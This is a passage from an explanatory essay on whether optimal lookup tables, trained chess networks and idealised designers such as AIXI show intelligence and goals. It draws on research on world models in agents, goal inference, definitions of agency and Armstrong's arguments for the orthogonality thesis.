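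The theorem also requires a policy that lists one definite action per state, uses no memory and sees the whole state. Robby, the can-collecting robot, sees only five squares, so the theorem doesn't cover his table. The reward must depend on states alone and must differ between at least two of them. The goal "pick a direction and stick to it" fails this condition. "Left everywhere" and "Right everywhere" achieve it in any world, so learning that one of them is best for that goal gives no information about the world.

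The amount is the same for every goal that meets the conditions. The tables for goal A, goal B and a reward at position 2 all give 4 bits, and so would a table for an absurd goal. The amount also doesn't depend on whether the table came from value iteration, an exhaustive search or lucky coin tosses. The figure therefore measures knowledge of the world, not intelligence or computing effort. It happens to equal the 4 bits that "Right everywhere" scored on Yudkowsky's scale, because both calculations pick out one of 16 tables, but Yudkowsky's scale compares tables within one world, while this figure compares worlds.

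The finder can claim these bits only if they know that the table is optimal and what it is optimal for. A table found in a drawer doesn't come with either fact. People usually trust that a table is optimal because they trust whatever built it, as chess players do with endgame tables. So the finder's right to rely on the information often depends on the builder, even though the amount of information doesn't.

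The table also contains much less information than a map. Even without randomness, describing a world with four positions takes 16 bits, because each of the eight combinations of position and move could lead to any of the four positions. The table supplies at most 4 of those bits. It shows that Right is better than Left at position 2, but not where Right leads, how often it fails or how long the trip will take.

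### Tables that cover many goals

Ashby, who argued that a machine could outplay its designer, published a well-known theorem with Roger Conant in 1970, meant to show that anything good at controlling a system must contain a model of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, a good controller picks a definite action in each state. The theorem counts that rule as the model. A rule of moving right in every state would qualify, though nobody could use it to predict anything.

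Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result for policies that take a goal as an input. A goal is a sequence of stages, such as reaching position 4 and then returning to position 1, or a choice between two such sequences. For every goal with up to d stages, the policy's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible policy. The world must have finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and fixed transition probabilities.

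Anyone with access to such a policy can estimate the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another. The error is at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((d − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 for goals with 101 stages and at most 0.024 for goals with 1,001 stages. Even for a policy only half as successful as the best one, the error is at most 0.032 with 1,001 stages.

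The method infers probabilities from the policy's choices between bets. Suppose Right sometimes fails at position 2, and an observer wants to know how often it reaches position 3. The observer gives the policy a choice between two tasks that begin with different moves. Both involve trying Right from position 2 a hundred times. The first succeeds if the machine reaches position 3 more than k times, and the second succeeds otherwise. The policy's first move shows which task it chose. As the observer raises k, a competent policy switches from the first task to the second when the second becomes more likely to succeed. If it switches near k = 70, the probability that Right reaches position 3 is about 0.7.

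The proof makes no assumption about how the policy works internally, so it applies to a lookup table whose situations include goals and past events. Such a table would be enormous, but someone who found it could recover a map of the world and run value iteration on it to plan for a goal the table doesn't cover. The table would preserve what the builder knew about the world, but not the builder's method of planning. It would also be strong evidence about its builder's range, because the two tasks in each bet are opposites and the table has good entries for both.

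Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can't usefully limit any of the probabilities from a policy that is optimal only for the immediate results of its actions. This is compatible with the formula of Harwood and colleagues, which can hold even when only the first step counts, because an observer can rule out many possible worlds without usefully limiting any one probability. For example, learning that Right is more likely than Left to reach position 4 in one step rules out half of the possible worlds, but Right's own probability of getting there could still be anything above zero.

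Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random world with 20 states and five actions. An optimal table for one goal in that world would provide about 46 bits of information. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not guarantee that the recovered models would be accurate, but on average they were. The errors shrank at about the rate the theorem predicts as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their world.

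Even so, the theorem guarantees only that the policy encodes a model. As Richens and colleagues point out, the agent may not use that model to plan, and a table certainly doesn't.

### The builder's aim

Richens and colleagues fit their result into a set of three problems. Planning takes a world and a goal and finds a policy. Their method takes a policy and a goal and recovers the world. Inverse reinforcement learning takes a policy and a world and tries to recover the goal.

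Suppose the finder has a complete map of the row and wants to know what the builder wanted. If the builder was trying to earn as much reward as possible, goal A fits, but so does a goal that gives rewards of 1, 2 and 3 at positions 2, 3 and 4. This ambiguity is fairly mild, and the finder could narrow it by seeing what the same builder does in other worlds.

A deeper problem is the assumption that the builder was trying to earn reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide the source of a policy into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner may be perfectly rational, biased or incompetent. For any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function. For instance, a clerk who writes "Right" in every box regardless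 of the goal could have any goal.

A builder that maximises R leaves the same table as a builder that minimises −R, so the second possibility is especially hard to dismiss. A friend who wanted the walker to get home and chose the best turns would write the same card as an enemy who wanted the walker to stay lost and chose the worst turns for keeping the walker lost.

In the row, this takes two small changes to value iteration, setting the reward at position 4 to −1 and always taking the smaller of the two results instead of the larger. The final values become −8.1, −9, −10 and −10, and the smaller result is again the one for Right at every position. Watching this builder in other worlds doesn't help, because it and the ordinary builder will produce the same tables in all of them.

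A builder who maximises a goal is about as simple an explanation of the table as one who minimises the opposite goal, although most people would say the maximiser is simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity as the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward function together, and reversing both adds very little to that program. Some odd explanations are among the simplest. In one, the builder cares about nothing and always produces this table. In another, the builder gets a reward for each action that matches the table, and so wants exactly what the table does.

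Armstrong and Mindermann mainly study how to infer what people want from what they do. People constantly guess each other's goals and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as rational. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions. With lookup tables, we naturally assume that someone who works out thousands of correct entries wanted them to be correct. This is sensible, but it comes from what we know about people who make tables, not from the entries.

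The entries can still show that the result was probably not an accident. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) score a policy by how much better an observer can predict its actions by assuming it pursues a certain goal with some degree of competence than by guessing at random. In their example, a mouse chooses between left and right, with cheese on one side. The mouse scores 0.69 if it always goes to the cheese, 0.19 if it does so 80% of the time, and 0 if it chooses at random. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because always avoiding it is as unlikely to happen by chance as always finding it.

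MacDermott and colleagues mention that such a mouse could get a negative score instead. This would distinguish tables that serve a goal from tables that defeat it, but not the walker's friend from the incompetent enemy, because their cards are identical. The score also depends on which results the observer looks at. Any policy with definite actions gets the top score if the observer allows taking those actions to count as the goal, so a high score of that kind is uninformative.

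### Crossing the controls

The finder could also test how the table performs when the machine changes. Suppose someone crosses the wires of the machine's controls, so that Right moves it left and Left moves it right, but leaves every table entry the same. "Right everywhere" now takes the machine to position 1 and holds it against the left-hand wall. Averaged over the four starting positions, the table's total for goal A falls from 9.28 to 0, the lowest possible, while its total for goal B rises from 0 to 9.28.

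Unlike the table, value iteration would produce "Left everywhere" if given a corrected map, and the machine would again score 9.28 for goal A. But a machine that ran value iteration before every move would go just as wrong as the table if it kept using its old map. The planning machine's advantage is that it has a map to correct, and correcting the map changes all the moves that depend on it.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, base their definition of agency on this difference. They count a system as an agent if it would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may be the best possible object for stopping the water, but it would stay the same if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

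The main example is a mouse on ice. It chooses left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips and ends up on the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips three quarters of the time, these two probabilities are swapped. A mouse that learns about the change will start choosing left.

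By this definition, the table alone is not an agent, but the table together with its builder is. Kenton and colleagues say the same of a thermostat. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would carry on as before. But if its designers had known about the alteration, they would have designed it differently, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent. They treat machine-learning systems the same way once training has finished and the policy no longer changes. In their view, simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

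The designers don't have to be available now, because the question is what they would have done. Even if the programmers of Block's conversation machine were all dead, it would still be true that they would have written different replies for a judge who spoke another language. A table made by coin tosses fails the test even when we include its origin, since crossing the wires beforehand wouldn't have changed how the coins fell. An exhaustive search passes, because it would try all 16 tables in the altered row and keep a different one, so agency in this sense doesn't require much intelligence.

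Kenton and colleagues also test what an agent values for its own sake, which bears on claim (c), that an intelligent agent can have any goal as its own final goal. They cut the link between one result and the next. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to changes in the ice, because it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. The same test could work on the builder whom aliens pay to plan paperclip production. If the payment stopped depending on the number of paperclips, a builder who wanted only the money would stop adjusting its plans to make more of them, while one who wanted paperclips would carry on. A finished table has the same entries whichever of these builders made it.

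In this test, paperclips will look like the final goal if the observer leaves out the payment. Kenton and colleagues accept that their method can classify the same thing differently depending on which variables the observer includes. MacDermott and colleagues criticise it for requiring someone to decide in advance which variables describe events and which describe the rules behind them, and for giving only a yes or no answer. The test also can't distinguish a builder that maximises R from one that minimises −R, because both would respond to crossed wires by producing "Left everywhere". Kenton and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that agents choose what is best for their goals.

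It can also be unclear where the builder ends. If the rules of ordinary chess changed to those of losing chess, neither the existing endgame tables nor the program that generated them would adapt on its own. De Man changed the program to handle losing chess, so the system that adapts to a change of that size has to include him.

### Worlds that keep growing

A defender of tables could reply that a larger table would handle crossed wires. If the machine can sense whether the wires are crossed, eight entries are enough for both cases. A world with four positions has 65,536 ways to assign a definite destination to each move, so 262,144 entries would cover all of them for goal A. Such a table would respond correctly to every change of this kind, but something would have to work out the responses beforehand.

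That works only for a limited set of changes. A theorem about policies in ever larger worlds covers what happens without such a limit. In the theorem, a lookup table is a finite list of situations with one default action for everything else, and a policy's score is the sum of its chances of success over all goals and starting positions. Even a perfect list can improve the score only in the finite number of cases it covers. In all other cases, the table does exactly as well as a machine that always takes the default action.

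For example, suppose the machine must visit the left-hand end of a row and then the right-hand end, and the rows have anything from two positions upwards. A machine that always goes Right succeeds only if it starts at the left-hand end. A simple rule, "go Left until you reach the end, then go Right", always succeeds. A list that covers rows of up to ten positions, with Right as its default, matches the rule at first but then runs out:

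| Longest row included | Starts from which "always Right" succeeds | Starts from which the list succeeds | Starts from which the rule succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 positions | 9 | 54 | 54 |
| 100 positions | 99 | 144 | 5,049 |
| 1,000 positions | 999 | 1,044 | 500,499 |

The list is 45 successes ahead of "always Right" in every line, while the rule pulls further and further away from both.

By the theorem, a policy can't be a finite list if its success grows faster than that of repeating any single action. If the policy runs on a machine with finitely many internal states, the machine must also contain at least two loops that lead to different actions, each of which it can go round any number of times. These loops let the machine treat infinitely many situations alike. In the example, one loop keeps it going Left and the other keeps it going Right.

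Someone who finds the table "Right everywhere" has evidence from only one finite world, so the table's perfect score there can't show whether anything more than a list was involved. Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only the loops, not a map, a plan or a goal, and a clockwork toy that reverses the first time it hits a wall also has those loops.

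## Chess networks trained on a search engine's choices

A finite list of answers does no better than its default action in cases it does not cover. A neural network trained on such a list can do much better in those cases. A neural network is a program whose output depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training automatically adjusts the parameters little by little until the output is close to the right answer on many examples. The parameters then stay fixed, and the network also gives answers for inputs that were not among the examples.

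Chess is a good place to test such answers because engines can supply billions of examples, yet almost every new game soon reaches a position that the examples don't include.

### Copying Stockfish's evaluations

At Google DeepMind, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained networks to copy the chess engine Stockfish 16:

1. They took 10 million games that people had played on Lichess and extracted about 530 million different positions.
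2. For every legal move in every position, Stockfish searched ahead for 50 milliseconds and estimated the chance of winning after that move. This gave 15.3 billion labels, about 24 years' work for a single copy of Stockfish.
3. They divided the scale from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins and trained a network to predict, from a position and a move, the bin that held Stockfish's estimate.
4. To play, the network makes a prediction for each legal move, and a short program picks the move with the highest expected chance of winning. Neither of them searches through the moves that might follow.

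The networks are trained on labels from Stockfish. The largest network has 270 million parameters, which take up about 1.1 gigabytes at 32 bits each. The labels take up 13.4 gigabytes at 7 bits each, so the network can't store each one separately. A compressed table is still possible, because the labels would fit if they compressed as well as the Syzygy endgame files.

Tests on new positions are better evidence. Ruoss and colleagues gave the network 10,000 chess puzzles, and only 1.33% of the starting positions were in the training set. The network solved 95.4% of the puzzles completely, and Stockfish solved 99.8%. Stored answers to the starting positions could therefore explain only a tiny part of the network's success. The overlap was larger in ordinary test games, where 14.7% of positions were in the training set, mostly from the first few moves.

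In fast games against people on Lichess, the network reached an Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, of 2895, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. In a tournament between programs, it reached only 2299, while Stockfish, at the speed used for the labels, reached 2711. With a lead of about 400 Elo points, as Stockfish had here, a player is expected to score about ten times as much as the opponent.

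Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap between the two Lichess ratings. People often resign lost positions and programs don't, the two groups rarely play each other, and programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

The network also has two known weaknesses. Its input is only the current position, so it can't detect when a repeated position is about to make the game a draw. It can also fail to finish a game it is winning. The labels give every forced checkmate a 100% chance of winning, so the network isn't trained to prefer a quick one, and it may switch between plans until it no longer has a winning position. To address this, the program plays Stockfish's choice when both the network and Stockfish rate the network's top five moves above 99%. For those moves the program is more like Block's two-way radio, because the teacher chooses the move.

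### Later networks and the grandmaster label

In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 191 million parameters on games by Leela Chess Zero, an engine that uses a neural network to guide its search. The network learned to predict how Leela distributed its search among the possible moves. With one evaluation per position, it reached a rating of 2374, against 2299 for the network of Ruoss and colleagues, and used about a fiftieth of the computation. It reached 2466 when it instead evaluated the position after every legal move.

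In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) think the label "grandmaster" goes beyond the evidence. Online ratings run well above in-person tournament ratings, and nobody has tested these networks in slow games. This is a fair objection to the label, but it doesn't affect the results on unfamiliar puzzles.

Miłosz and colleagues also tried to improve Monroe's network without a stronger teacher, by having it play itself without searching and adjusting it according to the results. The highest-rated version gained 16.6 ± 8.3 Elo points, and its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.7%. They note that some of that gain is probably luck, because they picked the best of many versions. Search still helps a great deal. An older Leela network reached 2858 Elo in the tournament of Ruoss and colleagues when it could search.

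### Direct and amortised optimisation

The LessWrong post *deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization* distinguishes two ways of finding good answers. Direct optimisation, which Stockfish uses, works out an answer when a problem arrives. Amortised optimisation, which the network uses, learns from a collection of solved problems and then answers new ones quickly.

Labelling the 530 million positions took Stockfish as long as answering the same number of questions directly would have. The network therefore saves Stockfish's time only if people consult it more than 530 million times. Ruoss and colleagues weren't trying to save time, and they say their networks are too slow for computer tournaments.

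An endgame tablebase also reuses earlier work, but each entry covers only one position. Amos (2022) explains in *Tutorial on amortized optimization* that amortised methods exploit the structure that similar problems share. If a knight fork wins material in thousands of labelled positions, a network can learn to recommend forks in unlabelled positions.

According to the LessWrong post, a direct optimiser can find better answers by searching for longer, and may end up doing something very different from anything it did before, while an amortised optimiser is limited by its examples and how well the network generalises from them. Many systems combine the two methods, as Leela does when its network suggests which moves to search. People also use both, relying on habit in familiar situations and planning when a problem is new and they have the energy.

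A network trained by amortised optimisation might also contain some direct optimisation. According to the post, this is difficult for current networks, which pass each input through a fixed number of steps, but a commenter replied that nobody knows what a direct optimiser requires. Studies of Leela's network partly support the commenter. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) found that the network considers its own future moves in certain positions. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider alternative lines, although this varies greatly between positions.

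*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes learned preferences that override look-ahead in a Leela network. In some puzzles with a single winning move, the network's middle layers arrive at that move and the final layer replaces it with a safer one. Miłosz and colleagues found a similar pattern in the results of Monroe's network, which ranked the right move second in 71% of the puzzles it failed. It isn't known whether the network of Ruoss and colleagues also looks ahead.

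### Positions unlike the examples

A new position may still closely resemble positions in the training set. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár ran a harder test in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025). Before training, they removed from Ruoss and colleagues' data every position where a side had more pieces of one type than it starts with, such as three queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. They then trained a network of the same size to predict Stockfish's best move. The program did not prevent the network from choosing an illegal move.

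| Positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles of the excluded kinds | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Positions from ordinary games | 100% | 56.3% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Invented positions with up to 15 white knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

In Chess960, the pieces on the back row start in a shuffled order. The network's 22.7% score in Chess960 understates its ability, because most openings offer several reasonable moves and Stockfish can rank only one of them first. In positions with many knights, the network still usually makes legal moves but shows almost no ability to pick good ones.

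Mészáros and colleagues conclude that the network has learned how the rules of chess combine and hasn't just memorised patterns. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* gives more weight to memorisation. It tested how well a 270-million-parameter network represents ideas such as control of the centre, and attributes a 10–20% drop in recognition in Chess960 positions to memorised patterns.

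These findings are compatible. A pure table would have had no entries for the excluded positions, and a search with the correct rules would not have played worse just because the positions were unfamiliar. The network is somewhere between the two, and it behaves more like a table as positions get stranger.

### Who found the move

Suppose the network solves a puzzle that was not in its training set. Applying Block's test means looking for someone who had already thought of the move for that occasion, but nobody had. The programmers didn't think of it, and Stockfish never analysed the position.

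The quality of the network's moves still depends on the labels. If someone replaced every label p with 100 − p, the same training would produce a network that recommended terrible moves just as consistently. Stockfish supplied the information about which moves are good, and training produced a network that could extend it to new positions. But neither Stockfish nor the training procedure computed the answer to this puzzle, which didn't exist until the network produced it.

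The network's competence is therefore only partly borrowed. Earlier calculation explains why its parameters are good, but doesn't fully explain its success in a new position. Suppose the walker's friend had written cards for a thousand towns, and the walker had noticed that wide roads usually lead to the centre. If the walker then crossed a new town without a card, the friend would deserve some credit, but the walker would have found the way.

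The comparison has a weak point, because the walker noticed the pattern unaided, while the training procedure did the equivalent for the network. If training counts as the network's own learning, the ability to generalise belongs to the network, as a child's skill belongs to the child. If training counts as part of building the network, finished before it played, more of the competence is borrowed. Block's remarks favour the first reading, since he expected an intelligent machine to have its own means of learning. But the finished network has none, so it doesn't fit his description well.

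A network can also surpass all of its sources. Mészáros and colleagues mention earlier work in which a network trained on the games of many human players played better than any of them, partly because their individual mistakes averaged out. Its skill could not have been borrowed from any one player, although the group as a whole supplied the good moves.

### Chollet on skill and its source

Chollet would look for intelligence in the training. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines it as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its built-in knowledge, the amount of experience it had and the difficulty of generalising from that experience. He writes that "skill is merely the output of the process of intelligence". Someone who can supply unlimited experience or built-in knowledge can produce a highly skilled system that has little or no intelligence.

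A lookup table is the extreme case, since it can have perfect skill without acquiring any. The finished chess network handles new positions but doesn't learn from them, and its parameters are the same after a thousand games as they were before the first.

The training procedure acquires skill, so it is the best candidate for intelligence in Chollet's sense. But it needs an enormous amount of experience. When Ruoss and colleagues used only 10,000 games, the larger networks began to overfit, doing better on the training examples but worse on new positions. The procedure would probably score low for efficiency on Chollet's measure, even though it produces an excellent player.

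This supports the distinction between a system's success and its intelligence, which is part of the objection to the table argument. It also gives us less reason to infer that a skilful system had an intelligent builder, because a builder can make up for poor learning with more data.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's work, grants that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the ordinary notion of intelligence reduces to it. Most people would still call a chess master intelligent if a brain injury left her unable to acquire any new skill but able to solve unfamiliar chess problems. Chollet could reply that solving an unfamiliar problem already takes some adaptation, but then the network might also deserve a little credit for the puzzles it solves.

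*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects to how Chollet applies the definition. His tests use a particular kind of abstract puzzle, so they may measure aptitude for those puzzles rather than general intelligence. This is more a problem for the tests than for the distinction between skill and learning, which doesn't depend on them.

### What the opposite goal would take

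The network has no input for a goal, so its aim comes from the labels. Flaws in those labels are why it switches between quick and slow checkmates. *Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data* (2024) tested where chess-playing language models get their aim. The training examples included a sentence telling the model that checkmate was its goal. Without this sentence, a small model still gave check or checkmate more often as the number of examples grew, doing so on 10% of its moves after 100,000 examples. The paper concludes that the model learned the objective from the games.

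The easiest way to make the network of Ruoss and colleagues play to lose is to pick the move with the lowest predicted chance of winning. This takes no retraining and should lose ordinary games quickly. But the resulting player would probably be poor at the variant losing chess, because Stockfish's estimates are based on both players trying to win ordinary chess from then on.

The shortcut works even less well for a network that only predicts the best move, such as the one by Mészáros and colleagues. The move it ranks last is one Stockfish would rarely choose, but not necessarily the worst one.

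Mészáros and colleagues tested their network, without retraining it, on Horde, a chess variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything White has. The network won 31 of its 250 games as White and more as Black, but it finished last, behind even the weakest setting of the engine it faced. They interpret the network's play with Black as a partial adaptation to the new goal. A simpler explanation is that capturing pieces is usually good in ordinary chess too. Losing chess, where the aim is to lose all of one's own pieces, would be a better test, because habits from ordinary chess would lead to bad moves.

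Stockfish couldn't play Horde because its program is written to seek checkmate, so Mészáros and colleagues had to use Fairy-Stockfish, a version that supports chess variants. A builder that optimises directly therefore can't necessarily pursue different goals, since someone may have written a single goal into its program.

Retraining changes the aim more thoroughly, but it can damage the old skill even when the new aim is closely related. Miłosz and colleagues trained a copy of Monroe's network on puzzles alone. Its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its rating fell by 258 points, and it lost 730 of 1,000 games against the original.

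To train a network for losing chess, researchers could have a suitable engine label millions of positions and then repeat the training. They could also train it without a teacher. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, which starts from random play and learns from games against itself, using search to choose its moves. Given only the rules, which determine who wins, it reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go within 24 hours. Each game needed its own network, and, as *Learning to Play* (2026) notes, a network trained for chess can't play Go well.

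*Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) applied the method to nine altered versions of chess, including one with a changed goal, where stalemate counts as a win. In *A Self-Trained Engine for a Chess-variant*, Algeskog, Erngård and colleagues (2024) used the same combination of self-training, a neural network and tree search to build an engine for losing chess. The training method is therefore goal-general across a wide range of games, although the networks it produces are not. Unlike value iteration, the method is not guaranteed to find the best moves.

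Parts of a trained network may still be useful for a new goal. Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021), in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, moved networks between board games that differed in board size, pieces or victory conditions. They matched inputs and moves that had the same meaning in both games, such as "one of my pieces is here", and copied the corresponding parameters. Some networks played the new game successfully at once, and others after more training. The matching ignores differences in the rules, so a network moved to a game with the opposite victory condition would at first play toward the old one.

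## Armstrong's superhuman designer and planners that serve another's goal

AlphaZero's training method can build strong players for many games, but it needs clear rules and a definite result. Armstrong imagines a builder without these limits, which has impossibly large resources and a goal, G, that could be almost anything. Its task is to design and train an AI that could exist in our world and achieve G here. Using its vast intelligence, the builder produces the most effective AI that real-world limits allow. Armstrong concludes that this AI is the highly intelligent agent with goal G that the orthogonality thesis requires.

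Armstrong's argument explicitly relies on the designer's intelligence, and he says it doesn't matter that the designer could never exist. Whether a design would work does not depend on who thought of it. If a character in a novel sketches a bridge that would stand up, such a bridge is possible. The designed AI also differs from an optimal lookup table because it could do its own planning as it acts, in which case its competence would be its own by Block's test.

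### AIXI

Armstrong's model for the designer is AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent by Marcus Hutter, one of the two authors of *Universal Intelligence*. AIXI starts with no knowledge of its world and receives an observation and a reward at every step. It chooses each action like this:

1. Consider every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards.
2. Discard the programs that conflict with what it has seen so far.
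3. Give the remaining programs weights, halving the weight for each extra bit of length, so that simpler explanations count for more.
4. For each possible plan, work out the total future reward that each program predicts, and average these totals using the weights.
5. Take the first action of the best plan, then start again with the next observation.

Suppose only two programs remain, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter one gets four times the weight, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If Right would earn 5 according to the shorter program and nothing according to the longer one, Right is worth 0.8 × 5 = 4. If Left would earn 2 according to the shorter program and 15 according to the longer one, Left is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 15 = 4.6, so AIXI goes Left.

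This procedure is the same whatever the rewards are for. Value iteration reads its goal from a list, whereas AIXI has to learn from experience what earns rewards. To switch AIXI from goal A to goal B in the four-position row, someone would only need to connect a different signal to its reward input.

The real AIXI considers infinitely many programs, and no computer could run it. Armstrong offers a second ideal designer, a supercomputer outside the universe that understands the laws of physics and calculates what will happen. It would advise an obedient agent inside the universe.

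### Whether the designer settles the question

An unlimited designer can find any possible design, but it can't produce an impossible one. Suppose someone asks it for a perfect chess program only 100 bytes long. It could test all 2<sup>800</sup> candidates, or about 10<sup>241</sup>, and hand over the best. That program might still play badly, because perhaps no program so short can play perfect chess. Likewise, if no efficient real-world agent can have goal G, the designer can't produce one. Anyone who says the designer would succeed is already assuming that such an agent is possible.

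Armstrong seems aware of this. He lists seven claims that someone who denies the orthogonality thesis must accept about some goal G. The first is that no efficient real-world agent can have G. Others are that the unlimited designer would fail to build such an agent, that a highly motivated human society would fail even with a million years, and that no training or evolution could produce one. He says the later claims follow from the first and only illustrate how strong it is. The example of the designer therefore makes the denial look implausible but doesn't disprove it.

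The designer rules out differences in design skill as an explanation of why some goals might be unreachable. AIXI is equally good at finding designs for every reward signal, so if efficient agents exist for some goals but not for others, the difference must come from real-world limits on resources. Yudkowsky similarly points out that researchers have formulas for agents with enormous computing power that would pursue any goal they were given. A critic must think that people could make these agents efficient if their goal were to protect all sapient life, but not if it were to make paperclips. Yudkowsky knows of no reason to expect this. That is a fair challenge to critics, though an actual efficient agent would be better evidence.

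Armstrong's list also makes denying the thesis look more extravagant than it is. A commenter on his 2012 draft pointed out that the listed claims would be extraordinary if they concerned a goal chosen beforehand, but the critic needs them to be true of only one goal out of a vast number. In the draft, one unreachable goal was enough to refute the thesis for superintelligent AIs that people build. The published paper instead refers to "large categories of goals", which makes the thesis easier to defend but allows more exceptions.

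Armstrong thinks it much less likely that every superintelligence people could build would end up with one of a few goals, because designers who wanted something else would see the danger and try to prevent it. He repeats an online commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry. Another commenter on the draft suggested that an AI might need philosophical ability to improve itself beyond some point, and that this ability might lead all such AIs to one goal, since philosophers tend to avoid arbitrary choices. Armstrong asked why philosophical ability should do this any more than mathematical ability would. The commenter still thought the possibility too likely to dismiss.

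The argument has another gap. The designer wants G to happen, but doesn't necessarily want an AI that cares about G. In the four-position row, the simplest effective design for goal A is the table "Right everywhere", so the designer may hand that over.

### Whose intelligence and whose goal

The orthogonality thesis is about how a single agent's intelligence relates to its final goal. Someone who offers an optimal lookup table as an example must therefore show that the intelligence and the goal belong to the same agent, which leads to a dilemma.

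If a table counts as intelligent because it succeeds, then for any goal that a reward function can express in a finite world, some table has the highest possible competence at it. This argument isn't circular, because the proof that a best table exists doesn't mention a builder. But a defender of the orthogonality thesis also needs a broad account of what it is to have a goal, such as Armstrong's test of reaching similar outcomes from different starting positions. On these terms the thesis is true and follows almost directly from claim (a), that best actions exist for every goal, but we learn nothing from it about agents that think.

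If the intelligence belongs to the builder, it should be paired with the builder's own final goal, which the table doesn't reveal. The friend who wrote the walker's card may have been doing a favour, earning a fee or passing the time. The card shows only that someone could work out the way home. Each such table supports claim (b), that something can compute the best actions, for one goal.

The table argument is persuasive when people combine the builder's intelligence with the table's goal. The friend knows the town and the walker wants to get home, but this doesn't show that either of them has both the knowledge and the wish. One way to avoid this problem is to treat the builder and the table as a single system, as Kenton and colleagues do. The system must then contain both the goal and the intelligence, and often the goal belongs to somebody else.

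### Builders that do not share the goal

Armstrong describes several intelligent agents that would serve G without caring about it. In one case, a powerful and truthful being orders a human society to design an AI with goal G. It will reward them if they succeed and destroy them if they fail, and it promises that nobody will ever use the AI, so they have no moral reason to refuse. The designers may detest G, but they do the work because they want to survive. Similarly, someone with a gun to their head will work hard at the smallest details of what the gunman wants, and the threat doesn't change how intelligent they are. The planner whom aliens pay to make paperclips also serves someone else's goal, but for pay instead of under threat.

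Armstrong also gives the example of an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers people's questions about the world. Someone connects it to an agent of ordinary human ability that has goal G. The agent thinks of possible actions, asks the Oracle what each would lead to, and takes the one that best serves G. Together they form a superintelligent system with goal G, although the Oracle's own goal may be only to answer correctly.

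Chess endgame tablebases already work this way on a small scale, since they give only results and leave the choice of move to the player. A player who wants to lose can consult the same files and pick the worst move. But the files don't help a player who wants to finish the game with a knight in the corner, because they don't record where the pieces end up. To serve any goal, an Oracle would have to predict whatever that goal depends on.

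The agent also has to know what to ask. Forty yes-or-no choices allow about a trillion possible plans, and the agent can ask only about the ones it thinks of. It could ask the Oracle to suggest a plan, but the Oracle would then be searching for ways to achieve G as well as predicting results.

Armstrong uses the Oracle to challenge people who think that only agents with certain goals can be superintelligent. Any superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its actions and choose the best action. People who hold this view have to explain why an agent would lose that ability if its goal changed, or why nobody could make that ability available to an agent with a different goal.

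Armstrong also describes a trick with an AI that loves humans. People promise it something so good that it agrees to work towards G for a day. In the evening they switch it off without keeping the promise, and the next day they start another copy and promise the same thing. Switching the AI off can't change what it has already done, so if some program would work for G all day and then collect its reward, there is also a program that works for G all day and then stops. If the second day's inputs exactly matched the first day's, people could replay a recording of the AI's actions instead of starting a new copy. The recording would be a lookup table for G whose builder never cared about G.

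The trick fails if the AI guesses what will happen in the evening, and Armstrong accepts that it may not work on every AI. Even when the trick works, the AI acts out of love for humans all day, and it would stop working for G if it stopped believing the promise.

### From serving a goal to wanting it

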